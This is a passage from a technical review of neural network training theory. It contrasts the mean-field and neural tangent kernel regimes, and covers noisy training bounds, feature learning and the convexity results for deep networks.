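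Training on small batches also adds noise, but its strength depends on the weights, whereas the entropy term represents Gaussian noise that has the same strength in every direction and never stops. If a network without weight decay fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero, so the batch noise vanishes and the weights stop changing. Training with batch noise therefore does not in general lead to the Gibbs optimum, although Tsipory and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, stochastic gradient descent settles into a distribution that resembles a Gibbs distribution.

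Some noise of this kind helps the units move. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) studies networks without an activation function, trained with fresh random errors of size σ added to the targets at each step. With high probability, every unit leaves the neighbourhood of its starting weights after √(ln m)/(σ²η²√m) steps, up to a constant factor. The errors make the output weights oscillate, and the oscillations gradually shrink the input weights.

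Dropping the assumption of sizeable Gaussian noise weakens the results most. The guaranteed convergence rates are useless when the noise is weak, and without noise the general theorems have to assume that the flow converges.

### The kernel regime

The rival account starts from the same network with its output multiplied by a fixed number α, called the output scale:

f(x) = (α/m) Σⱼ uⱼ h(θⱼ, x).

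This α is unrelated to the log-Sobolev constant in the earlier sections. The mean-field network has α = 1, and α = √m gives the 1/√m scaling.

Write ũⱼ and θ̃ⱼ for the starting weights and f̃ for the starting output. To first order in the movement of the weights,

f(x) ≈ f̃(x) + (α/m) Σⱼ [(uⱼ − ũⱼ) h(θ̃ⱼ, x) + ũⱼ (θⱼ − θ̃ⱼ)·∇h(θ̃ⱼ, x)].

The right side is linear in the weights. Its features, h(θ̃ⱼ, x) and ũⱼ∇h(θ̃ⱼ, x), are random but fixed, so with a convex loss the training problem is convex in the weights themselves.

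The approximation holds if the weights barely move, which a large α ensures. If every unit moves a distance r in a direction that helps, the outputs change by about αr, so r only needs to be of order 1/α to change them by a fixed amount. The neglected second-order terms are then of order αr², or 1/α. But α cannot grow faster than √m, because the variance of the starting output, which is of order α²/m, would then diverge.

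The same scale makes training fast. Write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i. For squared loss without a penalty, and with units moving at velocity −∇V as before,

drᵢ/dt = −(2α²/n) Σₖ Kᵢₖ rₖ,

Kᵢₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ [h(θⱼ, xᵢ) h(θⱼ, xₖ) + uⱼ² ∇h(θⱼ, xᵢ)·∇h(θⱼ, xₖ)].

K is the neural tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above some κ > 0, the root-mean-square error falls at least as fast as e^(−2α²κt/n), whatever the targets are. A unit's speed is at most 2αC times that error, where C bounds the gradient of u h(θ, x). Adding up over all time, no unit moves further than

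C n (starting root-mean-square error)/(ακ).

This argument is circular, since it uses small movement to keep K stable and a stable K to bound the movement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the standard solution. The proof assumes that K is stable up to some time, derives a tighter bound on the movement than the assumption requires, and concludes that the assumption never fails.

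An example without an activation can be solved exactly. Take one training input x = 1 with target 1 and units that compute uθx. Half of the units start at (θ, u) = (1, 1) and half at (1, −1), so the output starts at 0. During training, both weights of each unit in the first half grow to some size s, and those in the second half shrink in magnitude to 1/s, until the output α(s² − 1/s²)/2 reaches 1.

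| Output scale α | Final size of the growing weights | Final size of the shrinking weights | Factor by which K grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.48 | 0.22 | 10.05 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.005 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 1.00005 |

The error reaches zero in every row. At α = 100 the network is almost exactly a linear model, while at α = 0.1 the units that reduce the error come to dominate the network.

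In 2020, Chen, Cao, Gu and Zhang connected the two regimes for noisy training with weight decay. In Tsipory and colleagues' summary, if α is above a threshold, an infinitely wide network's loss falls like e^(−2α²κt/n) to a floor that shrinks as the noise weakens. The distribution of units stays close to its starting point, even though individual units may move far.

The kernel regime gives explicit rates for finite networks and arbitrary targets, which the mean-field theory does not. The first proofs, however, required impractically wide networks. Fang and colleagues' 2020 survey reports one bound that grows like n⁶, or about 5 × 10²⁸ units for the 60,000 images of MNIST. Tsipory and colleagues list a later bound of order n^(5/3)/d for two-layer networks, or about 120,000 units for MNIST's 784-pixel images, ignoring constants and logarithms.

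The neural tangent kernel theory has two gaps as an explanation of trained networks. It assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, but weight decay of ordinary strength pulls them away. It also assumes that the features never change, so it cannot explain how a network learns good ones. In 2019 an exact kernel for convolutional networks classified 77 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Fang and colleagues note in their paper on deep networks that this was 5 percentage points below the matching trained network and at least 15 below the best architectures of the time.

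### How far the weights of real networks move

For the 2020 survey, Fang and colleagues measured how far the weights of two-layer networks moved during training on MNIST. At a width of 10,000, the weights ended closer to their starting values when α was larger. With α = √m, they also ended closer in wider networks. Fang and colleagues then compared the training curves of a 1,000-unit network and its linearisation. The curves almost coincided on a synthetic task with 100 inputs but differed noticeably on MNIST.

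In experiments at a width of 5,000, three ordinary choices moved the weights further: a large learning rate, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), and starting input weights with variance 1/d instead of 1. The first two also made the network perform better than its linearisation. Another test compared a network linearised at random weights with one linearised at weights from a generative model of trained networks. Both fitted the training images almost perfectly, but the second did much better on test images.

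These results agree with the theory, but the networks were small and the dataset was easy even by the standards of the time. Later work covers more realistic networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that one finite network can behave either way depending on its output scale. It also cites work in which the two infinite-width limits lead transformers, the architecture of current language models, to qualitatively different solutions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit. Their effective kernel moves towards the target function during training, which can greatly reduce the number of examples they need when the initial kernel suits the task poorly.

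*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) objects to the usual name for the kernel regime, "lazy" training, because the hidden layer as a whole changes however wide it is. A rough calculation supports the objection. With α = √m, each of the m units moves a distance of order 1/√m, so their squared movements add up to a constant. But the squared length of all the weights grows like m, so the relative change goes to zero as m grows.

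The evidence that the networks of Tsipory and colleagues can leave the kernel regime comes mainly from a tanh network 160,000 units wide, trained on ten images of digits. With enough noise, this network also reached a lower loss than its linearisation. The weights of the two models still pointed in almost the same direction, no doubt partly because they shared their starting weights and noise. Because it used only ten examples, the experiment shows only that the theorem's setting does not force the network into the kernel regime.

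### A task where features save examples

The clearest argument for the mean-field account concerns the number of training examples needed. The 2020 survey's comparison of order d examples with order d² comes from a classification task that Wei, Lee, Liu and Ma constructed in 2019. Only two of the d input coordinates determine the label. The pair (x₁, x₂) is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), the other coordinates are random signs, and the label is +1 if x₁ is non-zero and −1 if x₂ is non-zero.

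Four ReLU units compute the label exactly:

y = max(x₁, 0) + max(−x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0).

Their total weight, the quantity that weight decay on both layers penalises, is 4 for every d. The inputs have length about √d. By a standard bound, a network with total weight B trained on n such examples predicts new data as well as its training data, up to an error of order B√(d/n). Since B stays at 4, the number of examples only has to grow in proportion to d to keep this error from growing.

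A kernel method's features are fixed before training, so they cannot favour the two coordinates that determine the label. On these inputs the label equals x₁² − x₂², but a kernel built from randomly oriented features treats all d(d + 1)/2 products of two coordinates alike. With d = 1,000 there are about 500,000 products, and the method needs on the order of 500,000 examples to identify the ones that determine the label.

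This advantage comes from the ℓ1-type penalty, which a kernel method lacks. The advantage depends on the task, since selecting features would not help if the label depended equally on all d² products. The upper bound also concerns the optimum of the regularised problem, so it applies to a trained network only if training reaches that optimum.

### More than two layers

With a second hidden layer, the output is no longer linear in one distribution, and the infinite-width limit is hard even to define. If each weight starts as an independent draw with variance 1 and the network averages over 10,000 units in the layer below, the inputs to the next layer's units differ by only about 0.01. In the limit, all units in a middle layer are identical. Fang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Modeling from Features* that they remain identical to one another throughout training.

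The 2019 paper on deep networks restores convexity by repopulating each layer in turn. Let ρ(a) be the distribution of first-layer units, ρ₀(a) a fixed reference distribution, and q(a) = ρ(a)/ρ₀(a). A second-layer unit b gives unit a the weight w(b, a). Replace this weight by

w̃(b, a) = w(b, a) q(a)

and average over ρ₀ instead of ρ. The input to every second-layer unit stays the same, so the first layer's distribution disappears from the loss. Repeating the step at each layer leaves an output that is linear in the last layer's weights over a fixed family of features.

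The regulariser decides whether the whole problem is convex. Ordinary weight decay on w becomes

∫ S(a)/q(a) ρ₀(a) da, where S(a) is the average of w̃(b, a)² over the second-layer units b.

S is linear in the distribution of second-layer units, but S/q is not jointly convex, since the determinant of its second derivatives is −1/q⁴. This is why the paper has only a weaker result for weight decay. The special regulariser for which it proves convexity becomes

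∫ M(a)²/q(a) ρ₀(a) da, where M(a) is the average of |w̃(b, a)|.

This is the same jointly convex function μ²/ρ as in the two-layer problem, and M is also linear in the distribution of second-layer units. Fang and colleagues conclude that every local minimum is global.

The theorem requires every layer's distribution to be positive on the same regions as its reference, which is a very strong condition for a unit with infinitely many incoming weights. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the average of their squares equals their variance exactly, so populations with variances 1 and 1.1 do not overlap. The theorem therefore does not apply to this pair, although the networks differ only by a 5 per cent rescaling. The theorem also does not cover training. In the 2020 survey, Fang and colleagues list as an open question whether gradient descent can find the optimum of this convex problem.

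Later convergence proofs for deep networks do not use convexity in the distribution. Fang, Lee and colleagues show that if training converges for a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the layer below, it ends at a global minimum. Pham and Nguyen, in *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for any depth, using starting weights that are correlated across layers so that the middle layers do not collapse. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) shows that training can converge only to a global minimum under the maximal-update scaling. This scaling sets the starting weights and learning rates so that every layer keeps changing at infinite width.

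In outline, Pham and Nguyen argue that where training stops, the loss derivative multiplied by any feature must average to zero over the data. If the units are varied enough for their features to approximate every function, the loss derivative must then be zero for every input. This argument fails with weight decay, which adds its own term to the gradient. None of the three results proves that training converges, and neither does the theorem of Chizat and Bach.

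### Noisy training of deep networks with finite width

The theorem of Tsipory and colleagues avoids both infinite width and the assumption of convergence, at the price of a loss floor and a very large width. Let β be the inverse of the noise strength and m the width of each hidden layer. With the scaling that deep-learning software uses by default, the floor is, up to constants,

- β e^(−cm/(βn ln n)) + n/β with one hidden layer,
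- β e^(−cm/(βn ln n)) + n²/β with more.

The first term is small only if m is much larger than βn, and the second only if the noise is weak. Together these conditions require a width of order n² for one hidden layer and n³ for more, up to logarithms. For MNIST, n³ is about 2 × 10¹⁴ units per layer. Noise-free proofs that keep the weights near their starting values need smaller widths, about n^(5/3) for one hidden layer and n² for more. Tsipory and colleagues accept a larger width so that the weights can move further from their starting values.

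The requirement that β grow at least like n looks unavoidable. An earlier theorem bounds the gap between the loss on new data and the training loss, and this gap vanishes if β grows more slowly than n, even when the targets are random. Random targets can't be predicted, so the loss on new data stays large, and the training loss must then be large too.

The zero-loss result for one hidden layer, in which the noise eventually stops, holds with probability close to 1 if the input dimension is much smaller than √n. MNIST images have 784 pixels and √n ≈ 245, so MNIST does not meet this condition.

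The theorem, the strongest for finite deep networks, doesn't extend to the mean-field scaling, in which the problem is convex over distributions. Under that scaling, the weight decay term in the floor requires β to be at least of order nm, but the proof requires m to be at least of order βn, and these conditions cannot both hold. Tsipory and colleagues suggest that the theorem doesn't extend because their argument preserves good properties of the starting weights, whereas a mean-field network has to develop new features that depend on the targets.

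### The claim to explain deep learning

The 2019 paper on deep networks claims in its abstract that its result "can satisfactorily explain the practical success of deep neural networks". For ordinary weight decay, the argument is that practitioners regularise so weakly that the loss dominates the objective. The objective is then nearly convex after repopulation, so all local minima have nearly the lowest loss.

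This reasoning assumes infinitely many units and overlapping distributions, and it concerns minima, not the path that training takes. The path matters, since Boursier and Flammarion's ReLU networks get stuck at any width when the starting weights are tiny. The kernel regime also explains why training is easy, with explicit convergence rates, so easy training is not evidence for this theory over the kernel regime.

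Repopulation differs from the kernel account in its prediction about which features a network ends up with, and that prediction has some support. The separation of the function from its features is correct, the ℓ1-type penalty follows from it, and Wei and colleagues' example shows how much such a penalty can help. Fang and colleagues' own experiments also support it. On a one-dimensional target built from three nested functions, the trained network's sampling error fell sharply when they went from two hidden layers to three, and only slightly with a fourth. But this was a small regression task with the special regulariser, and it does not show that the theory describes the networks people use in practice.

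Fang and Zhang were more cautious in a 2020 survey with Dong than in the 2019 paper they co-wrote. They described the theory of deep networks as "still quite limited" and the whole field as "still in its infancy".
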